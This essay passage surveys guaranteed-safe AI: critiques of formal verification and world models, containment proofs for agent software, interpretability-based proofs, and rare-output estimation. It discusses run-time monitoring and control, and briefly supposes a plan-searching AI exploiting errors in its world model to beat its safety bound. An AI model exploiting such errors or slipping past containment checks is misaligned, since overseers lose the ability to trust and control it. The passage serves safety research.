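In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who supports formal methods as part of a portfolio, argues that this programme's advocates promise too much. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. The talk's example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence harmless to humans, although biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

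The point about size has a partial answer. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the verifier to check each output before anyone acts on it, much as a run-time monitor checks the next few seconds of a trajectory, instead of requiring a proof about the network's weights. Writing proofs has also become easier. Cao, Song and colleagues showed that language models can already write machine-checked proofs of barrier conditions for small explicit systems, but neither this nor checking outputs supplies a world model.

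The dispute over world models is harder to settle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. It can represent people by a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then hold for all of them. They also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. A set that included every possible reaction would include, for almost any text, a person harmed by it, so no useful chatbot could pass. If the set leaves some reactions out, someone has to show that they don't occur, which again requires measurement.

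Dalrymple and colleagues also calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps in the model holds for the real system with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for unknown disturbances. But the bound ε must hold in the situations that the AI system itself brings about. A system that searches for high-scoring plans in a model may find plans that exploit the model's errors, and then an ε measured on ordinary data is too low.

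Some critics think the programme promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification may itself refer to probabilities, and that the aim is a quantified level of risk. Another commenter on the same response to critics supports run-time monitoring but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true only if the guarantee is unconditional. If a guarantee depends on a model, monitoring whether the model still fits is a good way to find out when the guarantee no longer applies.

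*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system, however much computing power it has, is limited in handling individual cases that contain too much information. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar impossibility result in its title. Such results do not rule out a proof about a particular system, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. In practice, the missing world model is the more serious obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

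### Smaller proofs and estimates

A developer can also prove properties of the software around an AI model without verifying the model. *Containment Verification* (2026) does this for AI agents, which act through a fixed set of software commands. The software's state is explicit because programmers defined it. A proof might show, for example, that the agent can never delete a file without approval, whatever the model outputs. It could not show that the agent's messages are honest, because honesty is not a property of a command and its arguments.

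The proof applies to a simplified description of the software, not to the Python program that runs, and it omits timing and hardware faults. The paper also reports a subtler failure, in which a specification passes every check but leaves the running system's safety unmonitored. For example, a rule about deletions is trivially true if the formal description contains no deletions. The paper proposes also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can happen.

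Other researchers hope to prove properties of networks by first understanding how they work. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this as an alternative to a separate world model, but expect a good policy to often be more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing well.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that examined a network trained to add numbers and produced a Python program that also adds numbers. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls it a toy example. The proof is about the program, so the guarantee holds only if the program replaces the network.

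*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), keeps the network and proves a lower limit on its accuracy. Their networks pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. That is impossible for a large model, so a proof has to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. Small irregularities in the weights were an obstacle because the proof's allowances for them add up. The proven limit also applies to average accuracy, so a proof that accuracy is at least 95 percent does not show which inputs fail.

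When no proof is possible, it may still help to estimate how often a model produces a dangerous output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling, using small language models and inputs from a precisely defined distribution. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, draws them more often and corrects the estimate for this. Another fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare cases. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

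These estimates are not upper bounds. Suppose an output occurs with probability 10⁻⁹ because of one kind of input and 10⁻⁷ because of another. If the search finds only the first kind, a thousand samples may give a steady estimate near 10⁻⁹, which is about a hundred times too low. The error is not visible in the samples, because they almost never include the second kind of input.

Whether such an estimate should count may become a legal question. Tegmark proposes that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without "provable safety bounds", but adds "quantitative safety bounds at least". A statistical bound could meet the second requirement but not the first.
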